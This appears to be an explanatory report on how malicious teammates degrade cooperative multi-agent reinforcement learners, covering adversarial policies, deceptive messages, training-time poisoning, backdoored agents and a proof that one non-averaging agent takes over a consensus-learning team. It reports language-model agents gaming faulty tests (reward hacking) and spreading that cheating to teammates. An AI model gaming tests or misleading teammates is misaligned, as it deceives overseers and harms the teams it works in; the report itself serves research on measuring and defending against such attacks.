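# Does a cooperative learner degrade when its teammates are malicious?

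## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains several agents to earn a shared reward. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, traffic signals and teams of video game characters. Many of its methods make agents rely on one another. An agent may learn to predict its teammates, average its estimates with theirs, act on their messages, or behave as they expect. This reliance works well when all the teammates share a goal, and researchers assume they do in most of the experiments behind these methods.

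*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that rewards agents for acting as their teammates expect. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledged that they had not studied "the possible degradation of behaviors when agents align to malicious teammates". Their tests did include adversaries, but on a separate side that the method treated as opponents from the start. They also paired agents with partners from other training runs, which were unfamiliar but had the same reward. They did not test a malicious teammate, which is a team member that pursues an objective opposed to, or different from, the team's while the others treat it as a partner.

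"Degradation" could mean that the team scores worse or that the learner itself takes on harmful conduct. If a robot misses a delivery because a teammate has parked across the aisle, the team's score drops even though the robot's own conduct hasn't changed. Much confusion comes from treating a lower team score as evidence that the learner's conduct has become harmful.

### From one agent to a team

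In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as learning a policy that maximises expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights.

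The standard model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes in full. A small example, adapted from a navigation task that Ma and colleagues used, has most of its parts. Three agents move around a square that is two units wide and contains three goals. At each of 25 steps, an agent can stay put or change its velocity in one of four directions. The state is the position and velocity of everything in the square, but each agent observes only what is within half a unit of it. Suppose the team earns one point per step for each goal an agent covers. If the agents take five steps to reach separate goals and then stay there, the undiscounted return is 20 × 3 = 60.

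Formally, each agent i has a local policy π_i that maps its own history h_i, the record of what it has observed and done so far, to an action. The three local policies together form the joint policy π, and the team looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the joint action, all three moves at once. The reward R is a single number for everybody. That is what makes the problem cooperative, and it's also good cover for a traitor. If the score sticks at two points a step, agent 1 cannot tell from the reward whether agent 3 is lost, broken or hostile. All it has to go on is its own history.

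Solving such problems exactly is infeasible at any realistic size. Even with only five moves, two possible observations and three steps, an agent can meet 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, which gives 5^7 = 78,125 deterministic policies for one agent and about 477 trillion for a team of three. Practitioners therefore make learning easier, most often through centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including every agent's observations and actions and even the true state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. In value decomposition networks, a simple scheme that Amato describes, each agent scores its own possible actions. The algorithm adds up the scores of the chosen actions and uses the error in the total to correct every agent's network. A team member that throws reward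 away during training therefore also disturbs what the others learn about their own actions.

The same framework can describe language-model agents, which are language models that take actions or exchange messages over several steps. The prompt is the observation and the whole response is the action. According to Amato, the most common approach uses pretrained models as policies with no further learning.

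### How one member can do harm

The crudest way for a malicious agent to harm the team is to do no work. If agent 3 never moves towards a goal, the return in the example falls from 60 to 40, and the other two agents cannot make up the difference. Blocking lowers the return further. If agent 3 also keeps one honest agent off its goal, the return falls to 20. Neither method relies on a weakness in the honest agents' policies.

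A subtler method, which does exploit a weakness, is to train an attacker against a finished policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulated contests between two robots. In one contest, a runner must cross a line and a blocker must stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The trained attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it disrupted the runner's policy. When the experimenters hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same attacker. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so strange behavior alone was not enough. The attacker had to find postures that put this particular network in situations its training had not prepared it for.

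Gleave and colleagues chose these contests over team tasks because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task. The 20 points lost when agent 3 is idle are an example. So a drop in a team's score does not by itself prove that any agent learned badly.

Malicious teammates can also degrade a learner by sending false messages. In a Dec-POMDP, a message can be treated as one more action by the sender and one more observation for the receiver, so the framework can represent lies without modification. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) reports tests on communicating teams of four in which two randomly chosen members were malicious. The attackers quickly learned to mislead the other two. A trained message filter restored cooperation, though it took far longer to learn than the attack.

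The last way a malicious teammate can do harm is by changing what the others learn. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther et al., 2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A learner can play a, play b or do nothing. It earns 1 for matching its peer, 0 for a mismatch, and some amount r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The peer normally plays a, so the learner learns to play a and earns 1. Suppose an attacker controls the peer during training and plays a with probability p. The learner then expects p from playing a, 1 − p from playing b, and r from doing nothing. The attacker can make playing a or b least rewarding by setting p to one half, which gives the learner an expected one half from either. Doing nothing is then the learner's best policy whenever r is above one half.

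The learner has made no error, because idleness is its best choice when r = 0.6 and its peer tosses coins. The damage appears if we then freeze that policy and bring back an honest peer who always plays a, since the learner collects 0.6 when it could have had 1. The attack fails when r = 0.4, because no behaviour by the peer can then make idleness the best choice. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding in general whether a peer can force a given policy on a learner is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

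### Performance loss, inherited behaviour and carry-over

Performance loss is the fall in the team's return or success rate when a malicious teammate is present. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review, cites a case from Lin and colleagues (2020) in which compromising a single agent cut a team's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 98.9% to 0%. A team's win rate can fall this far without any change in the honest agents' own aims or habits.

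Inherited behaviour is harmful conduct, or a harmful objective, that the learner acquires from the malicious teammate and shows in its own actions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only a forbidden trick could pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheating teammate counts as malicious under the definition, even though it was not overtly hostile, because it pursued a pass mark when the instructions asked for honest work.

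Carry-over is degradation of either kind that remains after the malicious teammate has gone. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty.

Performance can stay low after an attack even if the learner has not changed. *BLAST* (2025) describes an attack on a team of pursuers in which one member carried a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Most of the honest agents' rewards stayed low for a while after the attack stopped, because the backdoored agent had led some of them into bad positions and they needed time to get back. This is carry-over of performance loss, but learning does not explain it. The idle learner in the coin-tossing example is harder to classify. Its policy changed and the loss outlasted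 the attacker, but it copied nothing and still pursued the same reward.

### Attacks during and after training

In an attack after training, the malicious teammate meets agents whose policies no longer change. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, explicitly assume that the defenders' policies stay fixed during the attack. The attacker they study is a Byzantine agent, a team member that may act arbitrarily, through fault or malice, without the others knowing which member it is. Fixed teammates are part of the environment from the attacker's side, so finding the most harmful behaviour becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a worst case is sure to exist. The assumption also has practical support, since Gleave and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model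 and then freeze it.

In an attack during training, the malicious teammate acts among agents that are still learning. Their changing behavior makes them harder to target, but the attacker can influence what they learn. Training in a closed simulator makes such an attack harder to arrange, but agents that must learn from live interaction with whoever is present don't have that protection.

The timing determines which outcomes are possible. A frozen policy is a fixed mapping from histories to actions. A teammate can steer the agent into histories where its actions may be disastrous, but can't change the mapping. In a new episode with an empty history and honest partners, the agent behaves exactly as it did before it met that teammate. A teammate can have a lasting effect on the learner only if something in the learner changes and stays changed, and in reinforcement learning that usually means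 the weights.

Language-model agents complicate this because their behavior can change a great deal while their weights stay the same. Their history is a long text, and they readily adopt methods and norms they find in it. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so anything the agents acquired came from context. The cheating habit should therefore fade when the context is removed, and it mostly did. When fresh agents took over the second problem with only their predecessors' written notes, 39% cheated, against 32% in the comparison group. A change in weights would not fade so easily, so an inherited habit is more worrying if the transcripts that contain it are later used as training data. Vaid lists that possibility as an open problem.

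### What each kind of evidence can show

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies agents that repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours'. It proves that a single agent that never averages, and pursues its own reward, leads all the others to maximise that reward too. This is an inherited objective in the strictest sense, and the proof establishes it for every case that meets its assumptions, which no experiment could do. But the theorem covers only one malicious agent, estimates that are linear in fixed features, and agents that all observe the full state. It does not cover deep networks with partial views, and Amato notes that theoretical results for learning in Dec-POMDPs are scarce in general.

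Controlled experiments can be run on those systems and can identify causes if the experimenter controls the right variable. Vaid's comparison of 94% with 4% is weaker than it looks because those teams wrote their own records, so the problems that led one member to cheat probably led the next to cheat as well. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the record instead, and one accepted cheat raised cheating in the same model from 44% to 96%, which is still a large effect but from a much higher baseline. A similarly controlled experiment on the question Ma and colleagues left open would train identical teams with and without a malicious member, then replace that member with an honest one and test again. Without the replacement, performance loss and inherited behaviour are hard to tell apart.

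Experimental results generalise less well than they appear to. Amato cites a review by Gorsane and colleagues (2022) of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, which found that most tested on a single environment and that a third reported no measure of uncertainty. A team that survives every attack in a paper may still fail against others. Gleave and colleagues, for example, retrained a victim until it could withstand their attacker, then ran the same search again and found a new attacker that beat it.

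Incident reports cover real deployments, with incentives and mistakes that nobody designed and that laboratories cannot stage. One good report is enough to prove that something can happen outside the laboratory. Showing why it happened is much harder, because there is no comparison team without the malicious member. Agents in a deployed team often run on the same model with the same instructions, so they may misbehave together without influencing one another. In Vaid's teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Someone reading only the log could easily mistake this for contagion. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

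## How the harm done by a malicious teammate is measured

Most experiments measure harm as a drop in the team's return or win rate. The size of the drop depends partly on how the task awards points. Three families of tasks recur in this literature: StarCraft battles, level-based foraging and particle worlds.

### The test environments and their scores

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team can lose a battle and still earn about half the maximum return. Each agent in this benchmark, which *StarCraft+* (2025) notes is still widely used, controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. The default reward, set out in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), is one point per hit point of damage dealt, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the highest possible return is around 20. In an imaginary battle against three enemies with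 100 hit points each, a win is worth 300 + 30 + 200 = 530 points before scaling. A team that kills two enemies, removes half the third's hit points and then dies gets 270 points, or about 10 after scaling. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could therefore report a win rate of 0% alongside a return that had fallen from 20 to 9.4.

Win rate is insensitive at both ends of its range. A team that used to win every battle easily and now barely wins each one still scores 100%. On three of the maps in the 2019 tests, no algorithm won more than 3% of its battles, so an attack could hardly have lowered the win rate there. Researchers often report only one such number. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane et al., 2022), a review, found that half of its main papers reported win rate and 31.3% reported return,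 and that only one type of metric was used for 19 of 29 environments.

In level-based foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual rules. Every agent and food item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. The agents' returns sum to 1 if they collect everything. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the task, in a version with two players and five items on a 9 × 9 grid. Refusing to help is a powerful attack in this task. Suppose two agents have levels 1 and 2, and the food items have levels 1, 2 and 3. If the level-2 agent stops collecting, its partner can collect only the level-1 item, worth 1/6 of the total, however well it plays.

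Particle worlds are flat squares in which simple agents move among landmarks. Ma and colleagues' navigation task, with three agents and three goals, is one example. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses two standard particle worlds. In Simple Spread, agents must cover the landmarks. In Simple Speaker Listener, one agent knows the target and must communicate it to another that can move. Researchers can measure behavior more directly in these worlds than in a battle. *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (2020) scores the honest agents by their average distance from the landmarks and the number of steps they spend within 0.1 of them, and scores the adversary separately.

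Gross and colleagues point out that a low team return does not show whether the agents' choices clashed or a single agent acted poorly. Their diagnostic compares the agents' predictions of future return. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict roughly the same return from the same situation, so if one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, the situation is worth testing. In most of their experiments, this method found more low-scoring episodes than random or genetic search did. It locates likely coordination failures, but disagreement between predictions is not evidence of malice.

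### Unavoidable loss, induced loss and carry-over

Return and win rate also do not separate harm that the honest agents could not have prevented from harm that better play would have avoided. In the earlier example of the square with three goals, the team earns 1 per step for each covered goal. Once the agents have had time to reach their places, a healthy team scores 3 per step. In the hostile case, agent 3 never covers a goal. It races agent 2 to whichever goal agent 2 is heading for and stops just short. Agent 2 has learned to leave a goal to a nearer teammate, so it turns away and tries another, where the same thing happens. Only agent 1 covers a goal, and the team scores 1 per step.

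The performance loss is 3 − 1 = 2. One point of this was unavoidable, because two agents cannot cover three goals. The other point is induced loss, the part that the honest agents could have avoided by responding better to the same malicious teammate. Agent 2 could have ignored the feint and driven onto the goal, and the team would have scored 2. In symbols,

V_healthy − V_actual = (V_healthy − V_best) + (V_best − V_actual),

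where V_best is the most that the honest agents could earn beside this same hostile member. The first bracket is the unavoidable loss and the second is the induced loss. Different third members give different splits:

| Agent 3 | Best possible score | Actual score | Unavoidable loss | Induced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Feints at goals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Physically blocks one honest agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

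The feinting agent and the blocking agent hold the team to the same score, but better training would help only against the feints.

Induced loss resembles cooperative regret, a measure from ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must work with partners they have never met. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperative regret as the return that a best response would earn with a given teammate, minus the return that the learner earns with it. To estimate the best response, an experimenter can freeze the hostile member and train new honest agents against it, but if those agents fall short of the true best response, the experimenter will underestimate the induced loss.

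Calling the loss avoidable also assumes that the honest agents know which teammate they have. Wang and colleagues give a one-step example in which two agents each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If the learner cannot tell them apart, its best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, which fails half the time with either teammate. By the definition its regret is one half, yet no single policy could have done better against both. In a longer task the learner could watch its teammate and adapt, so less of the loss would come from not knowing which teammate it has.

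The measured harm also depends on whether the honest agents have had a chance to adapt. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, argues that attacks on finished policies may exaggerate the damage because the learner never anticipated an attacker. In the example, a frozen agent 2 keeps falling for the feint, while one that is still learning might stop giving way after a few hundred episodes.

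An earlier game theory paper, *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009), makes a similar distinction. It studies traffic spread over parallel links, where one controller tries to keep delays low and a malicious one tries to raise them. It defines the "cost of malice" as the harm that remains even when the honest controller responds optimally. If delays grow linearly with traffic and the malicious controller has a fraction α of it, the honest controller's total delay is at most 1 + α/2 times its share of the original optimum. A malicious controller with 20% of the traffic therefore adds at most 10%. The older "price of malice" instead compares how selfish players fare when they respond to malice with how they fare when there is none. Malice can improve their outcome, because selfish players may behave better when they fear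 a malicious one. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security models for cryptocurrencies, calls this the "fear factor". A cooperative team that has not reached its own optimum could in principle improve in the same way, so a negative performance loss may be a sign that the team was badly trained before any teammate became malicious.

Carry-over is how far the team's score falls below 3 when the team runs again with a normal agent in place of the hostile agent 3. If agent 2 kept learning during the attack and now avoids goals altogether, the team scores 2 and the carry-over is 1.

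Two other things can lower a team's score after its attacker is replaced. The honest agents may be out of position when the attacker leaves, as in *BLAST*, so the test should start from a new episode. The replacement may also be unfamiliar to them, and Wang and colleagues note that agents trained to cooperate often do badly with unfamiliar partners, whether or not those partners are malicious. To account for this, the same replacement should also join a team that never met the attacker. If that team scores 2.6 and the attacked team scores 2, the attack accounts for only 0.6 of the attacked team's shortfall of 1.

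### The worst case and the attacker actually tested

All these figures describe one particular attacker, and a cleverer one might do more damage. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, define the security value of a policy π as the return it guarantees against every possible attack by the compromised members:

W(π) = inf_q E[ Σ_h R_h ],

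where q ranges over the ways in which those members can replace their own planned actions, R_h is the reward at step h, and "inf" picks out the lowest expected return. The return measured against any one attacker can only equal W(π) or exceed it. A good score against the attacker at hand is therefore an upper bound on the quantity that matters for safety, when a lower bound is what an operator would want.

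More data from the same attacker does not necessarily close the gap. Suppose a team can follow plan A or plan B, and a hidden traitor has the power to ruin one of them but never uses it. The records are the same whichever plan the traitor could ruin, so no analysis of them can tell which plan is safe. Sun and Wang use an argument of this kind to prove that, with unrestricted attackers, a learner's shortfall from the best guaranteed return can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, even though the learner loses nothing against the attacker it actually meets.

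Researchers can calculate the worst case if they have a complete model of the task. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) does this for one agent at a time, assuming that a single controller chooses the permitted policies for all the agents that hurt that agent most. The number of joint choices multiplies with each added agent, so researchers who work with deep networks usually train an attacker instead and hope that it comes close to the worst case.

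Training an attacker often fails to find the most harmful behaviour, so a test against that attacker can understate the harm. When Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against three simulated sumo wrestlers, two of the attackers won 62% and 45% of their matches, less than ordinary opponents did against the same wrestlers. Tests of defences have the same problem. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), several defences performed well against the attackers used in their training but failed against stronger ones at test time. One of them had earned a higher reward during training, which the researchers took as a sign that its training attacker was weak. Averaging over many test teammates has a related problem, because the result depends on which teammates the experimenter includes, as with the robustness measure in *Generating Teammates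 for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022).

Searching for the attacker that causes the greatest total loss will also tend to find blockers, against which no response helps. To measure how badly the honest agents have learned, it is better to search for the attacker that causes the greatest induced loss. Wang and colleagues generate training partners in roughly this way, but also require that a good response can still earn a decent return.

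### Tests for inherited behaviour

To see whether the learner has taken on harmful conduct, the experimenter has to remove the malicious teammate.

The simplest test is to run the learner alone and count its harmful acts, as Vaid did with cheating. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which acts are harmful. In the three-goal example, one might be stopping just short of a goal that no other agent is covering. The count means little unless it is compared with the count for a learner trained with honest teammates, because clumsy agents also stop short of goals. Some harmful acts, such as ramming a partner or sending it a false message, need a victim, so the learner should also be tested with new honest partners. If it feints at goals when paired with them, its old teammates' habits cannot be the explanation.

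Another test scores the learner's own actions by the attacker's reward, to check whether the learner has inherited the attacker's objective, as in Figura and colleagues' proof. If the attacker's reward is just the negative of the team's reward, every incompetent learner scores well on it. It's better to give the attacker a goal unrelated to the team's, such as standing in an empty corner, because a learner that later goes and stands there has acquired that specific goal.

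The experiment should also include teammates that are useless without being malicious:

- An idle teammate shows what the loss of one worker costs. In the example this is 1 point, so the second point lost to the feinting agent must come from something it does.
- A random teammate shows whether unfamiliar movement is enough to upset the learner. Gleave and colleagues found that this varies a great deal by task. In a simulated penalty shootout, opponents that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of games against trained players, although they almost never won in the other contests.
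- An incompetent teammate pursues the team's reward and is bad at it. An early copy of a normal agent, saved before it had finished training, would serve.

Comparing a malicious teammate with an incompetent one matters most while the learner is still training. Wang and colleagues explain that if a partner keeps returns low whatever the learner does, the learner gets little information about how to cooperate with anyone. It may then play badly with honest partners too. An experimenter who tested only a malicious teammate could mistake this failure to learn cooperation for a habit picked up from that teammate.

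### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how much performance a team keeps while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Researchers in this field have often used the words interchangeably. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each a formula. For a fixed joint policy π,

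J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s_0∼ρ_0} E_{π,u} [ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_t | s_0 ],

J_resilience(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s_u∼ρ_u} E_π [ Σ_{t≥t_u} γ^t r_t | s_0 = s_u ].

Here u is a disturbance drawn from a set U, r_t is the shared reward, γ is the discount factor and ρ_0 is the usual distribution of starting states. In the robustness formula, the disturbance acts throughout the episode. In the resilience formula, the disturbance has pushed the team into a state s_u by time t_u, and a new episode then begins from s_u with no further disturbance.

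Both formulas average over disturbances, so one catastrophic attack may barely change the score if many others are harmless. Both also measure the team's return rather than how much return it lost. A team that falls from 3 to 1.5 therefore gets a better robustness score than one that falls from 1.6 to 1.4, even though it lost far more. Since π stays fixed, neither formula measures inherited behaviour or any carry-over from learning. Low resilience here means that the team performs badly from the positions in which it was left.

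In two of the researchers' cases, small flying robots had only one of the two properties, robustness or resilience. In the first, with slight noise in their observations, the robots reached the area of their goals but could not hold a precise position. They flew normally once the noise stopped, so they were resilient but not robust. In the second, the robots coped with extra and larger obstacles, so they were robust, but they were not resilient. When they restarted close to the goal without the disturbance, they accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle. Their training had mostly started them farther away.

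Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, offer an alternative that does compare a team with its undisturbed self. They plot performance over time beside a reference curve and compute

J = (t_i + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r),

where t_i is the time of the incident, Δt_f is the time from there to the lowest point and Δt_r is the time allowed for recovery. F and G are the team's performance in those two periods as fractions of the reference. Suppose an attack begins at step 5, the score bottoms out at step 10, and observation ends at step 25. If the team averages 2 instead of 3 on the way down and 2.7 afterwards, F is 0.67, G is 0.9 and J is about 0.87. The time before the incident counts as perfect performance, so the same collapse gets a better score if it comes later.

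A score called "resilience" may actually measure robustness, depending on the experiment. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this score to groups of people and groups of language-model agents harvesting apples beside a bot that over-harvested in every episode. A score of 1 meant that a group did as well as an undisturbed baseline. Because the bot never left, the score measures robustness to the bot.

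### The study of 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues used their two formulas in the largest comparison of this kind. It covered 18 tasks from four environments, namely a pair of dexterous robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and power-grid voltage control. They trained teams with three common algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and varied 15 training settings one at a time to get 34 variants. They trained each variant on each task with five random seeds, which works out to 3,060 trained policies. They tested each policy once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, for a total of 82,620 tests.

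Six of the 13 disturbances corrupted what agents observed, six changed their actions, and one altered the environment, for example by changing the obstacles. The observation and action disturbances came in random, greedy and learned forms. Each form was applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one agent.

The single-agent action disturbances come closest to a malicious teammate, but they are milder than a fully hostile one. The affected agent follows ε·π̂ + (1 − ε)·π, a mixture of the harmful policy π̂ and its normal policy π, with ε = 0.2. It misbehaves on about one step in five and helps the team on the rest. In an appendix, the learned version acts with probability 1, which conflicts with the main text, so the strength of that attack is uncertain.

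Under mild disturbance, teams that cooperated better were also more robust and more resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances reduced performance more. The trend was strong overall (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience), but weak and not statistically significant for action disturbances alone (r = 0.37 for robustness). It became significant only after the researchers excluded MADDPG, which withstood single-agent action disturbances unusually well. They attribute MADDPG's robustness to the noise it adds to its own actions throughout training. The general advice to optimise cooperation first therefore has the weakest support when a teammate is hostile.

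A team's performance under one type of disturbance also predicted its performance under variants of that type much better than its performance under other types. Robustness to weak disturbances of all agents was also different from robustness to a stronger disturbance of one agent, so training with a little noise on every agent may not prepare a team for one malicious teammate. These correlations were lower, but the statistical tests do not show that they were zero.

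Training settings had a larger effect than the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Parameter sharing, where all agents use one neural network, reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience overall. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared network makes specialised roles harder to learn and is more vulnerable when a disturbance makes other agents depart from the common policy. Parameter sharing did help in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. In additional runs without disturbances, it raised the return on one StarCraft map from 11.6 to 18.6, but lowered the return from about 28,300 to 19,300 on a simulated running robot whose joints differ greatly from one another.

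Early stopping helped more consistently. In this study, it means saving the version of the team with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, rather than the final version. It improved robustness by 13.6% on average, cooperation by 2.9% and resilience by 2.5%. Some of that gain is to be expected, because the version is selected using the same kinds of score that the study then reports. But selection also matters because, in the training curves, robustness and resilience kept changing after cooperative performance had levelled off. An engineer who watched only the ordinary return would have had no reason to prefer one of those later versions to another.

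## Proofs about learners that average their estimates with teammates

Consensus learning, the averaging method in the proof by Figura and colleagues, suits teams that have no central computer to train them. Each agent receives a private reward, which may differ from everyone else's, and the team tries to maximise the average of these rewards, which no agent sees. For example, a delivery robot may know how late its own parcels are but not how late other robots' parcels are, so it has to learn what is good for the whole fleet from its neighbours' messages.

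### How consensus learning works

Figura and colleagues attacked an algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. In it, every agent i keeps three sets of adjustable numbers, or parameters. The first set, θ_i, determines its policy. The second, λ_i, gives its estimate of the team's average reward for each situation. The third, v_i, gives its estimate of the value function, which is the return the team can expect from each state. At every step:

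1. The agent acts, observes the new state and receives its private reward r_i.
2. It shifts λ_i slightly so that its estimate comes closer to r_i. It also shifts v_i, so that its estimate for the old state comes closer to r_i plus the discounted estimate for the new state.
3. It makes the action it just took more likely if the outcome was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. It judges the outcome by its estimate of the team's reward, and not by r_i.
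4. It sends λ_i and v_i to its neighbours, then replaces its own copies with a weighted average of what it holds and what it receives.

In step 2, each agent fits its estimate of the team's reward to its own reward, and the averaging in step 4 corrects for this. Suppose three agents have constant private rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and each wants to estimate the team's average, which is 3.33. Each agent moves its estimate towards its own reward, then averages it with its teammates' estimates. If the weights are equal, all three estimates settle at 3.33, and no agent has to reveal its reward.

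### One member that never averages

Now suppose the third agent keeps sending its estimate of 10 and ignores the estimates it receives. The two honest agents start at 0. If they only average, with a weight of one third on each member, their estimate x becomes (2x + 10)/3 in every round. It is 3.33, 5.56 and 7.04 after the first three rounds and tends to 10. The honest agents reach the right answer, 3.33, in the first round but then move past it because the third agent's estimate stays at 10.

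The honest agents' own rewards offer some resistance. If they also pull their estimate towards 0 with step size a before each averaging, x becomes (2(1 − a)x + 10)/3 and settles at

x = 10/(1 + 2a).

This is 8.33 when a = 0.1 and 9.80 when a = 0.01, and it approaches 10 as a shrinks to zero. The averaging is applied in full every round, while an agent's own experience changes its estimate only in proportion to its step size.

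The theorem of Figura and colleagues extends this to whole reward and value functions. While the policies stay fixed, every agent's λ and v converge, with probability 1, to the ones that the attacker would have reached alone. The limit for λ is the only solution of

Fᵀ D (R_j − Fλ) = 0,

where R_j lists the attacker's average reward for every combination of state and joint action, F holds the features from which the agents build their estimates, and D records how often the team meets each combination. The solution is the best available fit to the attacker's reward. The honest agents' rewards do not appear in the equation at all. A second theorem then lets the policies change. They converge to a point where no small change improves the estimated return, and that estimate now describes the attacker's return. The whole network therefore ends near a local maximum of the attacker's objective,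 up to the error in the estimates. The attacker can also invent the reward it learns from, which lets it choose the objective.

The proof first shows that the attacker's estimates converge, and then that everyone else's estimates converge to the attacker's. The first half requires a single attacker. Since the attacker never averages, nothing the others send affects its estimates, and the proof can treat it as a single learner with an ordinary reward. Two attackers with different rewards would pull the honest agents toward different estimates, and the network would not settle on one value. The first half also requires linear estimators, which are weighted sums of fixed features. If the features are independent, the equation above has exactly one solution. All the agents must use the same features, or averaging their parameters would be meaningless.

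The second half needs a connected network, so that the attacker's values reach agents with no direct link to it and disagreements die out. It also needs shrinking step sizes because, as in the scalar example, honest agents could resist the attacker a little if the steps stayed large. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the attacker can reach its own solution from any starting point, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random noise dies away. The steps for the policies shrink faster than those for the estimates, which gives the estimates time to catch up with each change of policy. Engineers often use constant step sizes, and the scalar example suggests that the takeover would then be large but incomplete.

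### The simulation and what the learners inherited

Figura and colleagues also simulated the attack, with neural networks in place of the linear estimators. Five agents moved around a 6 × 6 grid. Each had a target cell, and at every step it lost a point for each cell of distance from its target and another for each agent it collided with. All five exchanged parameters, and the honest ones averaged all five sets equally. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five agents reached their targets. When one agent ignored the others' estimates, only that agent reached its target.

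This result is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence for it. The attacker's reward depended on the other agents only through collisions, so agents that had fully adopted its objective would have had no reason to go anywhere in particular, except out of its way. Agents that had failed to learn would also have missed their targets. An attacker whose reward depended on where the other agents stood would have made a better test.

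The honest agents inherit the attacker's objective without copying its actions. Each one still adjusts its own policy from its own actions, and the agents share only their estimates of reward and value. In the grid, an agent that had inherited the attacker's objective would avoid the attacker's target cell, because a collision there costs the attacker a point, whereas an imitator would follow the attacker there and collide with it. Someone watching for behavior like the attacker's could therefore miss the takeover.

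The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the attacker leaves. In the scalar example, the honest agents would recover if they kept learning, because only their own rewards would then affect the estimate, which would fall by a fraction a (the step size) each round. With a = 0.1, it would take 21 rounds to drop from 8.33 to below 1. If the step size had already shrunk to 0.001, the estimate would start near 10 and take about 2,300 rounds. The shrinking step size that completes the attacker's takeover therefore also slows the recovery.

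### Discarding the extreme values

If at most H members are hostile, each agent can defend itself by discarding the H highest and H lowest values and averaging the rest. With H = 1, the two honest agents in the scalar example discard the 10 and stay at 0.

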